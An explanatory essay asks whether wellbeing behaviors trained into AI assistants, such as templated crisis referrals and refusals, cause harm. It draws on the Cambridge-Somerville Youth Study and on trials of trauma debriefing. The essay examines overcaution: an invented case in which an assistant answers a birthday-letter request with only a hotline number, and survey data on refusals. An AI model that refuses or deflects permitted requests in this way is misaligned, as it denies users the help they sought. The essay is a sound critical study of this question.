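# When well-intended wellbeing behaviors trained into AI assistants cause harm

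## What wellbeing behaviors are, and how help can harm

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train and configure them to protect and care for users as well as to answer questions. Wellbeing behaviors are the things an assistant does as a result. They can include giving a hotline number to someone in distress, declining a risky topic, suggesting a break or taking a comforting tone. Most of these behaviors look kind, but psychologists have found in controlled trials that many kind-looking interventions do nothing or cause harm.

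An invented exchange shows why it is hard to tell which sort a case is. A woman asks an assistant to help with a birthday letter to her sister. She says she wants to thank her sister for sitting with her in hospital after a suicide attempt eleven years ago. The assistant replies that it is sorry she is hurting, tells her she is not alone, and gives her 988, the US suicide and crisis line, and she closes the chat.

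The letter may have been a goodbye, and she may call the number that night. She may also be fine, and write the letter herself, annoyed. Or she may learn that mentioning the attempt turns any conversation into an emergency, and stop mentioning it, even to her doctor. The transcript is the same in every case. Even a researcher who followed her for a year would learn only what happened after this reply, not what would have happened after a different one.

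Users' own judgments are a limited guide to whether a wellbeing behavior helped or harmed them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who had used language models for mental health support and ten people who provide such support. One user recalled feeling angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later thought it had done the right thing. Another mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and felt infantilized when he was advised to speak to a doctor. The first user may well be right, but he can't know what would have happened if ChatGPT had responded differently. The same researchers also surveyed 53 users and professionals, who rated written scenarios in which an assistant refused to engage. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 extremely helpful, they rated the short-term effect 3.49 and the long-term effect 4.07, so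 they expected refusal to be slightly unhelpful at first and roughly neutral later. These were predictions by a small group of volunteers, and nobody checked them against actual outcomes.

### Where the behaviors come from

The hotline number in the invented exchange could have come from training based on written guidelines, from training without them, from instructions the company adds to each conversation, or from a separate program that monitors the chat. The user usually cannot tell which.

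OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. When a user talks of suicide, the approved reply acknowledges the feeling, encourages the user to reach out to someone and gives crisis numbers. A user who has lost a job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope should also get concern and a referral, but not directions to a shop. If a user expresses a delusion, the assistant should accept the emotion without endorsing the belief. OpenAI rejects a reply that opens by saying the assistant is not a therapist and goes straight to the hotline, and it wants the assistant never to "change or quit the conversation". The reply about the sister's letter is questionable by that standard because it dropped what the woman came to talk about. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers that call for extra care with topics such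 as self-harm and body image.

Writing a guideline does not ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind the spec or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and that a model may apply what it learned to new situations in ways nobody intended.

A system prompt, the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is more direct, and a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a long section on user wellbeing. If someone asks a purely factual question about suicide, Claude should end its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support. If someone seems to be in crisis, Claude should voice concern and offer resources, but avoid "safety assessment questions". Claude should also keep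 a warm tone throughout.

Such rules change quickly. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared unofficial copies of the prompts for two successive Claude models. Anthropic had added a rule against telling people that self-harm works for them and dropped a paragraph against fostering over-reliance on Claude. Breunig speculated that Anthropic dropped the paragraph because it led to abrupt endings or reduced use of the product. Companies also use the prompt to correct a model's behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and dealt with most of the problem by changing the prompt. Outsiders see only part of this because Anthropic publishes the core prompt but not other portions, as the programmer Simon Willison has pointed out.

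There is little agreement behind rules such as the one against safety questions. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, recommend instead that a chatbot should ask directly about the user's level of risk when it detects signs of crisis, and respond in proportion. They model this on how teachers, religious leaders and other laypeople are trained to spot a crisis and connect people to care. Neither document reports a comparison of how users fare under the two rules.

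The last source is the product around the model. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner with crisis resources appears, whatever Claude has written. Anthropic also has the system respond to fiction about suicide and to users who are worried about someone else. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and that it sends some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. A newer feature, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), carries short notes about serious safety concerns from one conversation into later ones. Notices that the user is talking to a machine can also come from the product.

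### How ratings install a behavior

Safety training rewards a model for replies that raters judge safe and discourages replies they judge dangerous. It changes the model itself, so its effects persist when there is no system prompt.

The developer first decides what a good reply looks like. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired replies, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising. Anthropic combines feedback from real people with material based on its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In a common version of the method, the model then writes several replies to the same message and raters pick the best. The raters may be clinicians, members of the public or a model judge, which is another language model that scores replies. People cannot rate every reply used in training, so the developer trains a separate model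 to predict their ratings. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the assistant to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely.

Small preferences can grow on the way. Suppose raters compare two replies to the woman with the letter and prefer the one with the hotline number 70% of the time. Their odds in its favor are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Suppose also that before training the assistant gave either reply equally often. In the idealized mathematics of this method, training changes the assistant's odds as follows:

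new odds = old odds × (0.7/0.3)^k

Here k is how hard the developer lets training push toward high scores. With k = 1, the assistant copies the raters and gives the number 70% of the time. With k = 4, the odds of giving it rise to about 30 to 1, or 97% of replies. The raters had only a moderate preference for the number, but the assistant now gives it almost automatically, and may also do so in response to messages that no rater saw.

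The calculation did not include how the woman fared over the following month. The rating is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. User satisfaction is another. Proxies are hard to avoid, and a clinician's judgment is better than most. Nobody needs a trial to know that an assistant should not give a suicidal person a method, but experts disagree on finer choices. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

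Tests of the finished model often rely on the same proxy. OpenAI's headline result in 2025 was a 65 to 80% fall in replies that did not fully comply with its guides, and in 2026 it again counted how often the model gave the intended safe reply. These are real improvements if the guides are right about what helps, but where a guide is wrong, following it still raises the score.

### Iatrogenic harm

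Doctors call harm iatrogenic when it is caused by the treatment rather than the illness. A drug's side effects are a familiar example. With AI assistants, distinguishing four kinds of iatrogenic harm is useful because each leaves different evidence.

In the simplest case, the help directly worsens the problem it was meant to relieve. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since several rules in the Opus 5 prompt guard against it. Claude should not suggest holding ice cubes or snapping a rubber band to cope with the urge to self-harm, on the grounds that such techniques reinforce the behavior. It should not give diet or exercise targets, even healthy ones, to someone with signs of disordered eating, because the numbers might encourage the disorder. Both rules rest on a hypothesis that the help itself can cause harm, and the prompt gives no evidence for either.

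Help that is harmless in itself can also take the place of something better. A soothing chat at midnight may replace a call to a friend, and a stock referral may replace a conversation that would have done some good. Kaveladze and colleagues argue that replacing such conversations with referrals hurts people who have no workable alternative. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who manages a disability with the help of chatbots. She said that without ChatGPT she wouldn't have a fuller social life and would just be "more alone and more sad". Whether displacement does harm depends on what the user would otherwise have had, which the company rarely knows.

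A wellbeing response can also discourage people from seeking help again. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a teenager who opens up about distress for the first time, gets a templated helpline message and takes it as a dismissal. Human helpers can have the same effect. A professional in the interviews described clients who resolved to tell her nothing more after she had to report their suicidal intent. A developer would have great trouble seeing this harm, because users who stop disclosing distress send fewer worrying messages, and the drop would look like an improvement.

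Finally, a harmless average can hide harm to a subgroup. If a referral message lowers distress by 1 point for 900 users out of 1,000 and raises it by 9 points for the other 100, the average change is zero. Such a message might help the man who came to accept ChatGPT's advice, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, but distress the woman with a disability, who avoids 988 because she fears location checks and a visit from the police. But anyone who splits results into enough subgroups will find one that did badly by chance, so suspected harm to a subgroup needs its own test.

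Leaving out a safeguard can do as much harm as including one. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 1,500 people per million. If a referral would spare one in a hundred of them serious harm, omitting it would leave 15 people per million users seriously harmed that week. Including it would harm the same number if referrals seriously harmed one in a hundred. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That is sensible as long as unneeded offers do almost no harm, which still has to be established.

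### What a control group adds

People tend to look for help when things are at their worst, so many of them feel better a month later whatever anyone does. Suppose 1,000 users report an average distress of 70 out of 100 on the day an assistant shows them a new support message, and 50 four weeks later. The company could truthfully announce a fall of 20 points. Now suppose it had randomly chosen half of 2,000 such users to see the message, and average distress fell from 70 to 50 in that half and from 70 to 48 in the other. The message would no longer look like a success, because distress ended up 2 points higher among the users who saw it.

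A randomized trial is one such test. It assigns people at random to receive an intervention or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the intervention, after allowing for chance. The comparison group often gets usual care, meaning whatever those people would have received anyway.

Dropouts can spoil a good trial. Imagine that a company offers an online coping course to 1,000 users and compares them with 1,000 others over a year:

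| Group | People | Harmed themselves | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Offered the course, finished it | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Offered the course, gave up | 600 | 45 | 7.5% |
| Everyone offered the course | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

The course seems to halve the risk when only the people who finished it are compared with the comparison group. The likelier explanation is that people who finish a course were steadier to begin with. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took up the offer. Here that comparison is 55 against 50, which shows no sign of a benefit, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

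For events such as self-harm, trials often report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event in one group divided by the rate in another. A value of 1 means the rates are equal, and 1.29 means the first group's rate is 29% higher. If 20 people in 1,000 would harm themselves in a year under usual care, a hazard ratio of 1.29 implies about 26 would, an absolute increase of about 6 in 1,000. Researchers put a range around the estimate to show which values fit the data reasonably well. A range from 0.95 to 1.75 would be compatible with both no effect and a 75% increase, so a company could not cite it as proof of safety.

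Researchers usually compare questionnaire scores using the standardized difference, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average). If one group averages 14 on a depression scale and the other 16, and the standard deviation is 10, the standardized difference is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With bell-shaped scores, a difference of 0.2 means that the average person in the better-off group is doing better than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Whether a positive difference is good depends on the scale, because a higher score is worse on a depression scale but better on a life satisfaction scale.

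## The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study: boys who were helped and did worse

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave boys near Boston several years of personal counseling to try to keep them out of crime. It was the first randomized trial in criminology, and researchers have followed the boys into their eighties and nineties. Most of the men who answered a questionnaire in middle age thought the program had helped them, but the treated group did worse than the control group, which suggests that the program harmed them.

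### Directed friendship

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, founded the study in 1935 with $500,000 from a family foundation. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, trace his motive partly to research on a Massachusetts reformatory, where 80% of the inmates went on to reoffend. Cabot decided that boys needed help before they ended up in court. He believed that the steady company of a good adult, which his staff called "directed friendship", could change how a boy turned out, and he wanted to test this.

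Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police recommended nearly 2,000 boys. Cabot's committee chose 650 of them, aged 5 to 13, from working-class neighborhoods. It mixed "difficult" boys with "average" ones so that a place in the program would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated every boy on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and the father's occupation, and paired boys with similar ratings. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair got a counselor, to balance the groups on characteristics the psychologists could not measure.

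The counselors started work in June 1939. They visited about twice a month for five and a half years on average, took the boys on trips, played games with them and advised their parents. Joan McCord reported in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) that over half the boys had tutoring, more than 100 had medical or psychiatric care and a quarter went to summer camp. She later said almost half went to camp. The control boys got no special services. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the staff to drop 72 boys from the program along with their matched partners, which left 253 pairs. The program ended in December 1945.

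### The first three follow-ups

Researchers checked on the boys three times in the next 35 years:

| Follow-up | Age | Outcome | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 14–22 | Boys who had appeared in court | 96 of 325 | 92 of 325 |
| 1948 | 14–22 | Offenses charged | 264 | 216 |
| 1956 | 22–30 | Men convicted of a serious crime | 107 of 253 | 95 of 253 |
| 1956 | 22–30 | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
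| 1975–79 | 45–53 | Men with at least one seriously bad outcome | 42% | 32% |

None of the gaps in 1948 or 1956 was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. McCord, then a young researcher, ran the second follow-up with her husband William, a sociologist. In *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (1959), the McCords again found no evidence that the program deterred crime. They found no difference in alcoholism either.

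McCord hoped a longer follow-up would show better results. Her son recalled on Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that she expected to find benefits using the new university computers. Her team traced the men through phone books and public records. One man's family said he had died in a car accident in Canada, but a researcher eventually found him alive and interviewed him in a bar. By 1979 the team had found records for 494 of the 506 men. The results surprised McCord so much that she restarted the analysis from scratch.

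The treated men did significantly worse on seven outcomes. They were more likely to die before the age of 35, to show signs of alcoholism, to show signs of mental illness, and to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure. Their jobs had lower prestige, and they more often found the work unsatisfying. Those who had committed one crime were more likely to have committed another. According to Northeastern University, which now hosts the study, the treated men did not do better on any outcome.

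The crime result is weaker than it sounds because it covers only men who had offended at least once. Assigning boys by coin toss doesn't make the offenders in the two groups comparable, even if the groups as a whole are. If the program had kept the mildest boys from offending at all, the remaining treated offenders would be more crime-prone on average and would reoffend more often, even though the program had harmed nobody.

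McCord also examined many more than seven outcomes. Her questionnaire covered marriage, education, smoking, politics and leisure, among other things. If the program had no effect and she made, say, 60 independent comparisons, chance should produce about three significant results, with one or two counting against the program. She found seven against and none in favor, which is more than chance would normally produce. But the seven overlap, since a man who drinks heavily is more likely to lose a good job and die young, so they are weaker evidence than seven separate findings would be.

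In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (1981), McCord combined the most serious outcomes into one measure. A man had a bad outcome if he was convicted of a serious crime, died before 35, or was diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the treated men, 42% had a bad outcome, compared with 32% of the controls. This comparison is cleaner, but McCord had already published the 1978 results and may have known which components would count against the program.

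A difference of ten percentage points means that about 25 more men did badly in a group of 253. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a range of 2 to 18 points, so the harm could have been anywhere from trivial to very large. Even at 10 points, about three in four of the treated men who did badly would have done so anyway, so a counselor could have read every case file without noticing that anything was wrong.

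### What the men remembered

McCord reported in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* (1990) that two-thirds of the men who answered the questionnaire thought the program had helped them. Many spoke of it more warmly in person. Richard Parente, one of her research assistants, told Freakonomics Radio that men volunteered that they would have gone to prison without their counselors.

Like the user who came to think that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, these men could not know how they would have done otherwise. Among the control men, 68% avoided all the bad outcomes on McCord's 1981 list without a counselor, so a treated man who did well would probably have done well anyway. The questionnaires also missed treated men who had died young, perhaps because of the program.

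The men may have been right that their counselors were kind, and a good afternoon has some value in a poor childhood. But they could have been just as grateful whether the program had helped them, harmed them or made no difference, and a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have expanded Cabot's program. McCord concluded that neither the helpers nor the people they helped were good judges of the help's effects.

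### Why friendship might do harm

McCord considered several explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven. One was that the boys and their families may have come to depend on the counselors and coped worse once the visits stopped. Her son recalled that boys who spent longer in the program seemed to fare worse, which is consistent with this explanation. But the length of treatment wasn't random, and counselors may have stayed longest with the families in most trouble. Dependence should also have led to problems soon after the visits ended in 1945, yet the 1948 follow-up found no significant difference in crime.

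Labeling was another possible explanation. A boy whom a counselor keeps visiting may conclude that something is wrong with him. Cabot had included average boys so that the program would not publicly stigmatize its participants, but a boy could still draw that conclusion about himself privately.

When McCord tested her early hypotheses, she found some support for the idea that the program had raised the boys' expectations. The counselors had given the boys attention, outings and perhaps the sense that life would keep improving, but they could not give them good jobs. McCord thought the resulting disillusionment contributed to the bad outcomes. Disillusionment would explain why the treated men were less satisfied at work, but their less prestigious jobs would also explain it, even if their expectations had no effect.

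McCord later came to think the summer camps were a more likely cause. Her analysis suggested that boys who had gone to camp accounted for much of the program's harm. Gottfredson (2010) describes how boys at the camps may have bragged about delinquency and encouraged it in one another. Criminologists call it "deviancy training" when troubled boys reward each other for breaking rules. In *Cures That Harm* (2003), McCord argued that the camps had left plenty of unsupervised time for this.

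Counselors chose which boys went to camp, and McCord and her co-authors acknowledged that this could have biased the comparison. If counselors picked the boys they were most worried about, the campers would have done worse than their matched partners even if camp was harmless. The psychologists had paired the boys before the program began, so the pairing could not account for trouble that developed later.

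*Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* gives better evidence that peer influence can cause this kind of harm. It describes a trial of the Adolescent Transitions Program that randomly assigned some young people to group sessions on self-control. Observers saw their families getting on better, but one year and three years later the young people reported more smoking and their teachers reported more problem behavior. The increases were linked to what group members did in the unstructured moments between activities. In *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (2025), Brandon Welsh, the criminologist who now directs the Cambridge-Somerville study, still treats peer influence as the likely cause of the harm in that study.

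The study's relevance to AI assistants depends on which explanation is right. If the camps caused most of the harm, the study is a poor guide to a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. Dependence and raised expectations could arise much more easily with a chatbot, but the evidence that they harmed the boys is weaker.

### How much of the finding survives

The usual criticism of the 1978 analysis is that McCord had not yet found 26 of the men and did not analyze the rest in their matched pairs. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane argued in a conference paper that when one man is missing, the analyst should also drop his partner, because otherwise the groups may no longer be comparable. This is a fair point, but Welsh and colleagues note that McCord used matched pairs in 1981, when only 12 men were missing, and still found harm. Even if all seven missing control men had turned out badly and all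 five missing treated men had turned out well, the gap would still be about 7 points.

A more troubling problem is that the coin tosses seem to have favored the control group slightly. Welsh and colleagues cite a check by Gottfredson, who found that the controls started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics. For example, 62% of the control boys lived with both parents, compared with 56% of the treated boys. However, more of the control boys had unemployed fathers. These differences would matter little if the program had doubled the rate of bad outcomes, but they could account for part of a 10-point gap.

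When the staff cut the number of pairs in 1942, they decided which to keep partly by how well the treated boy cooperated and how much effort his counselor had already put in. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept all 325 pairs, as the 1948 follow-up did. Dropping uncooperative boys probably made the program look better than it was, while keeping boys who had already taken up a lot of a counselor's time may have made it look worse.

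In the fourth follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) studied deaths. By the end of 2017, 446 of the 506 men had died. The median age at death was 69 in the treated group and 70 in the control group. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before 40. The hazard ratio was 1.18, with a range from 0.98 to 1.41. No difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the harm McCord had seen in middle age did not persist. They suggested that the early deaths may have been a one-off.

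That conclusion is a little too reassuring. The range includes no effect, but it also includes a death rate 41% higher among the treated men, and every estimate pointed toward harm. The youngest cutoff the researchers tested was age 40, while McCord's was 35, so they did not directly retest her result. Nearly all the men had died by 2017, so comparing the number of deaths by then could not reveal much. The follow-up does make a large and lasting effect on survival unlikely, but it did not cover crime, drinking or mental illness in old age.

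The firmest result is that five years of skilled and expensive attention produced no detectable reduction in crime at any follow-up, although most of the recipients who gave an opinion believed it had worked. Given the 1981 comparison, the program more likely than not did harm, but the effect was probably modest and may be partly due to chance in how the boys were assigned to groups. Either way, McCord's recommendation to test social programs for harm as well as benefit holds. It doesn't depend on such programs usually backfiring, and they don't seem to. *Long-Term Follow-Ups of Criminological Experiments* (2021) reviews twenty major trials that tracked people for at least ten years, and the effects were generally good.

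## Psychological debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing is usually a single session held soon after an accident, attack or disaster. A helper asks people to talk through what happened and how they felt, and tells them what reactions to expect. The main aim is to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which flashbacks, avoidance of reminders and a constant state of alarm persist for more than a month. Many employers had adopted debriefing before anyone tested it in a good randomized trial. The trials then found that one session with an individual doesn't prevent PTSD, though it's less certain whether it does harm.

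### What happens in a session

Jeffrey Mitchell described "critical incident stress debriefing" in 1983 as a way to help ambulance crews. Atle Dyregrov published a similar version in 1989. Bisson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, sets out Dyregrov's seven stages:

1. The debriefer explains the purpose and the rules. Participants must say why they were there, but nothing more, and they agree to keep what they hear confidential.
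2. They go over the facts in detail and say whether they had expected what happened.
3. They describe what they thought at the time, and what they saw, heard, touched, smelled and tasted.
4. They talk about their emotions, such as fear, guilt, anger and helplessness. This is usually the longest stage.
5. The debriefer stresses that these reactions are normal and lists symptoms that may follow, including nightmares, irritability and detachment from other people.
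6. They discuss how to cope and how family and friends could help.
7. The debriefer may hand out a leaflet, and advises them to seek help if symptoms have not eased after four to six weeks.

Debriefing appealed to people for understandable reasons. The debriefer treats participants as normal people who have been through something abnormal, and tells them where to find more help. The method also had a respectable precedent. During the Second World War, the US Army's chief historian, General Marshall, gathered soldiers on the battlefield to reconstruct the fighting, and they told him it helped. Debriefing fit therapists' existing belief that people recover by facing painful memories.

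Debriefing spread far beyond ambulance crews. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists its use with police officers after shootings, train drivers who had seen people jump, jurors in disturbing murder trials and families of children having bone marrow transplants. Some British police forces made it compulsory, as did banks in Britain and Australia. Employers also hoped it might protect them from lawsuits. Bisson, who had learned the method as a British Army psychiatrist, called it a classic case of an innovation that entered practice without adequate research.

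### The burn and road accident trials

Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, randomly assigned 133 adults to a debriefing, alone or with a partner, or to no intervention. Thirteen months later, 16 people in the debriefed group (26%) had PTSD, compared with 4 in the control group (9%). Bisson's thesis on the same trial gives slightly different counts for those who completed the study, 15 of 57 (26%) against 5 of 46 (11%), a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance.

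The debriefed patients had been worse off from the start. Their burns covered 6.3% of the body on average, compared with 4.2% in the control group, and 25% had been in accidents that injured other people, compared with 4% of the control group. The person recruiting patients held the list of random assignments, which could have influenced who was put in each group. Bisson concluded that the debriefing most likely neither helped nor harmed the patients.

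In Bisson's study of burn patients, the debriefed group initially averaged 16.3 on a questionnaire about intrusive memories and avoidance, and the controls averaged 15.4. After 13 months, the debriefed patients averaged 19.5 and the controls 9.6. The small initial difference can't explain much of that gap, but the debriefed patients' more severe burns might. Once Bisson adjusted for burn size and initial score together, debriefing no longer had a significant association with the result.

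The other long trial, in an Oxford hospital, randomly assigned 106 road accident patients to an hour of debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident, or to no debriefing. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports on the 61 patients whom the researchers reached after three years. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in intrusive memories and avoidance. But among patients who had scored high on these symptoms in hospital, those without debriefing had recovered to the level of the low scorers, while those with debriefing still had symptoms.

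That comparison involved only about 17 people, and the high scorers in the debriefed group also had worse injuries. After the researchers adjusted for injuries, the effect was only marginally significant in some analyses. The debriefed group as a whole also reported more pain and poorer physical recovery at three years. An hour of conversation might conceivably have caused this, but the debriefed patients had worse injuries to their arms and legs, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that difference.

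A Dutch trial, *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, also pointed to harm among the people who seemed to need help most, which makes the earlier subgroup result harder to dismiss. The researchers randomly assigned 236 trauma survivors to a session on their emotions, a session of education about trauma, or neither. Average PTSD symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. But among people who were highly agitated at the start, those who had the emotional session had more symptoms six weeks later than those who had neither.

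### The pooled evidence

Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing for Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Most of the trials were poor in quality, and the reviewers could pool data from nine. The table gives their results for self-reported PTSD symptoms. Positive numbers mean the debriefed group had more symptoms.

| Time after trauma | Standardized difference | Range |
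|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| 1–4 months | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6–13 months | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

These numbers make a worthwhile benefit unlikely in the first year. They are weaker evidence of harm, because only one range excludes zero, and it barely does.

The review's most alarming figure is an odds ratio of 2.51 for PTSD at 13 months (range 1.24 to 5.09), meaning that the odds of having PTSD were about two and a half times as high in the debriefed group. It comes from the burn trial alone and seems to depend on the strong assumption that everyone who dropped out had PTSD. Thirty people dropped out, 20 from the debriefed group and 10 from the control group. Adding them to the 16 debriefed and four control cases in the 1997 paper reproduces the review's ratio and range exactly. Bisson's thesis, which counts only people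 who completed the study, gives a ratio of 2.93 with a range from 0.98 to 8.80, which is compatible with no effect.

The patients' opinions would not have revealed the harm. In the burn trial, 52% of those who gave an opinion called the debriefing "definitely useful", but their opinions were unrelated to how they fared. The Cambridge-Somerville men were also poor judges of their program's effects.

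### How talking might do harm

Most people recover from trauma without treatment. Bisson cites a study of rape victims in which 94% had the symptoms of PTSD when first interviewed, within two weeks of the attack, and 47% had them three months later. Among victims of other assaults, the share fell from 65% after one week to 15% after three months. These figures are rough because many participants dropped out. Even so, if everyone is debriefed, many people who would have recovered anyway are exposed to whatever risk debriefing carries.

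Debriefing may cause harm by disrupting this natural recovery. Putting the event out of mind for a while may be healthy, and urging people to talk may make them brood instead. The Oxford results fit this explanation, because the distressed patients who were not debriefed got better, but they don't establish it, because the trial did not measure brooding.

Another possibility is that debriefing brings back the memory without allowing enough time to process it. Therapists treat established PTSD by having patients revisit the trauma. This may make them feel worse at first, but their distress fades as they get used to the memory over repeated sessions. A single debriefing may end before that happens. In 1980 the psychologist Stanley Rachman, whose theory underlies debriefing, listed "excessively brief presentations" of disturbing material among the things that could hinder emotional processing.

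Debriefing might also create symptoms by telling people to expect them. Someone who has just heard a list of reactions may see a bad night's sleep as the start of an illness. The Dutch trial supports this explanation less than the previous one, because the researchers reported harm among agitated people from the session on emotions, not from the one on education. But this is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations, and nobody has shown which mechanism, if any, was at work.

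### The case for the defense

Defenders of debriefing reply that these trials did not test Mitchell's method, which brings together colleagues who have been through the same event. Marney, Johar and Allison describe it in *Is Critical Incident Stress Management Effective?* as a structured discussion for a homogeneous group. Members can hear that others felt the same fear, and can support each other afterward. A burn patient alone with a nurse gets neither benefit. Dyregrov argued that the group was essential and that the technique should not be used with individuals. Mitchell and his colleague George Everly argued that debriefing should be one part of a wider program, never a treatment on its own.

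The Oxford researchers concede much of this. Their patients, unlike rescue workers, were unprepared for highly stressful experiences, and their session lasted about an hour, while Mitchell's and Dyregrov's last at least two or three. Defenders can also point out that the debriefed patients in both long trials had worse injuries. In a comment published with the Cochrane review, the psychiatrist Martin Deahl argued that many people find debriefing helpful at the time, so it may be wrong to deny them that comfort for the sake of a control group, whatever happens later. He also thought rigorous trials of group debriefing would be extremely difficult in the chaos of a war or disaster.

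The defenders are right that trials with individuals cannot settle whether the group method works. Rose and colleagues accept this and make no recommendation about groups. They limited their conclusion to single sessions with individuals after a psychologist complained that it was too broad. But the defenders have partly narrowed the original claim for debriefing, because according to Bisson, Mitchell proposed it for individuals as well as groups in his 1983 article. Their argument also has little bearing on AI assistants, which usually talk to one person at a time, as the debriefers in these trials did.

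Researchers have since tested group debriefing in several trials. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* describes one in which Adler and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 952 US peacekeepers, in groups, to Mitchell's method, a stress management class or nothing. Debriefing had no significant overall effect on PTSD or depression. Among soldiers with the most exposure to traumatic events, those who were debriefed did better than those who took the class, but so did those who received nothing, which suggests that the class made outcomes worse. The trial was an imperfect test of Mitchell's method because the sessions took place in the last month of deployment rather than days after a particular event.

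A trial by Tuckey and Scott (2014) came closer to what the defenders had asked for. It randomly assigned whole brigades, with a total of 67 volunteer firefighters who had shared a traumatic event. Debriefing again had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress. However, the debriefed firefighters drank less alcohol afterward than those who had only been screened, and reported a better quality of life than those who had taken a class on stress. These may be real benefits, but they need replication because the trial was small and measured several outcomes.

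The best result for a group method comes from *Battlemind debriefing and battlemind training as early interventions with soldiers* (2009), a trial with 2,297 US soldiers back from Iraq. Battlemind debriefing, a version designed for the army, helped those who had seen the most combat more than standard stress education did. But the peacekeeper trial shows why a method that works better than stress education may not work better than no intervention. When British researchers tested an adapted Battlemind program against the usual briefing, they found no difference in mental health six months later.

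*Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a more recent meta-analysis, pooled controlled studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work. Four studies found a significant benefit and one found significant harm, but the studies together gave no consistent evidence that debriefing prevents or reduces PTSD symptoms. The defenders can therefore say that group debriefing has not been proven harmful, but direct tests have not shown that it does what Mitchell designed it to do.

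### What guidelines recommend now

According to *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, most treatment guidelines turned against routine single-session debriefing for adults after the first version of the Cochrane review. Rose and colleagues also called for an end to compulsory debriefing, and debriefing later appeared on a well-known list of potentially harmful therapies. A newer analysis in *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* found that debriefing did no better than inactive control conditions and sometimes did worse than no treatment.

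Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found that multiple-session programs had some benefits but judged the evidence too uncertain to recommend them for everyone exposed to trauma.

Mayou and colleagues still recommend immediate support and practical help for distressed people, followed by a later check for people whose problems persist. At least a fifth of road accident patients have lasting psychiatric problems and can benefit from a full course of cognitive behavioral therapy. Rose and colleagues also favor screening people and treating those who need it. For the first few days after a trauma, the World Health Organization and other bodies suggest psychological first aid, which offers comfort and practical help and lets the person decide whether to talk about the event. It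 avoids the feature of debriefing that researchers most suspect of causing harm, but Rose and colleagues warned that it also needed testing.

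## Online coping skills for people with suicidal thoughts: a trial of 18,882 patients

The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial tested a kind of help that resembles an AI assistant's more closely than debriefing does. Researchers sent friendly online messages to people who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts and offered to teach some of them a few coping skills. The people offered the skills went on to harm themselves more often than people the researchers did not contact.

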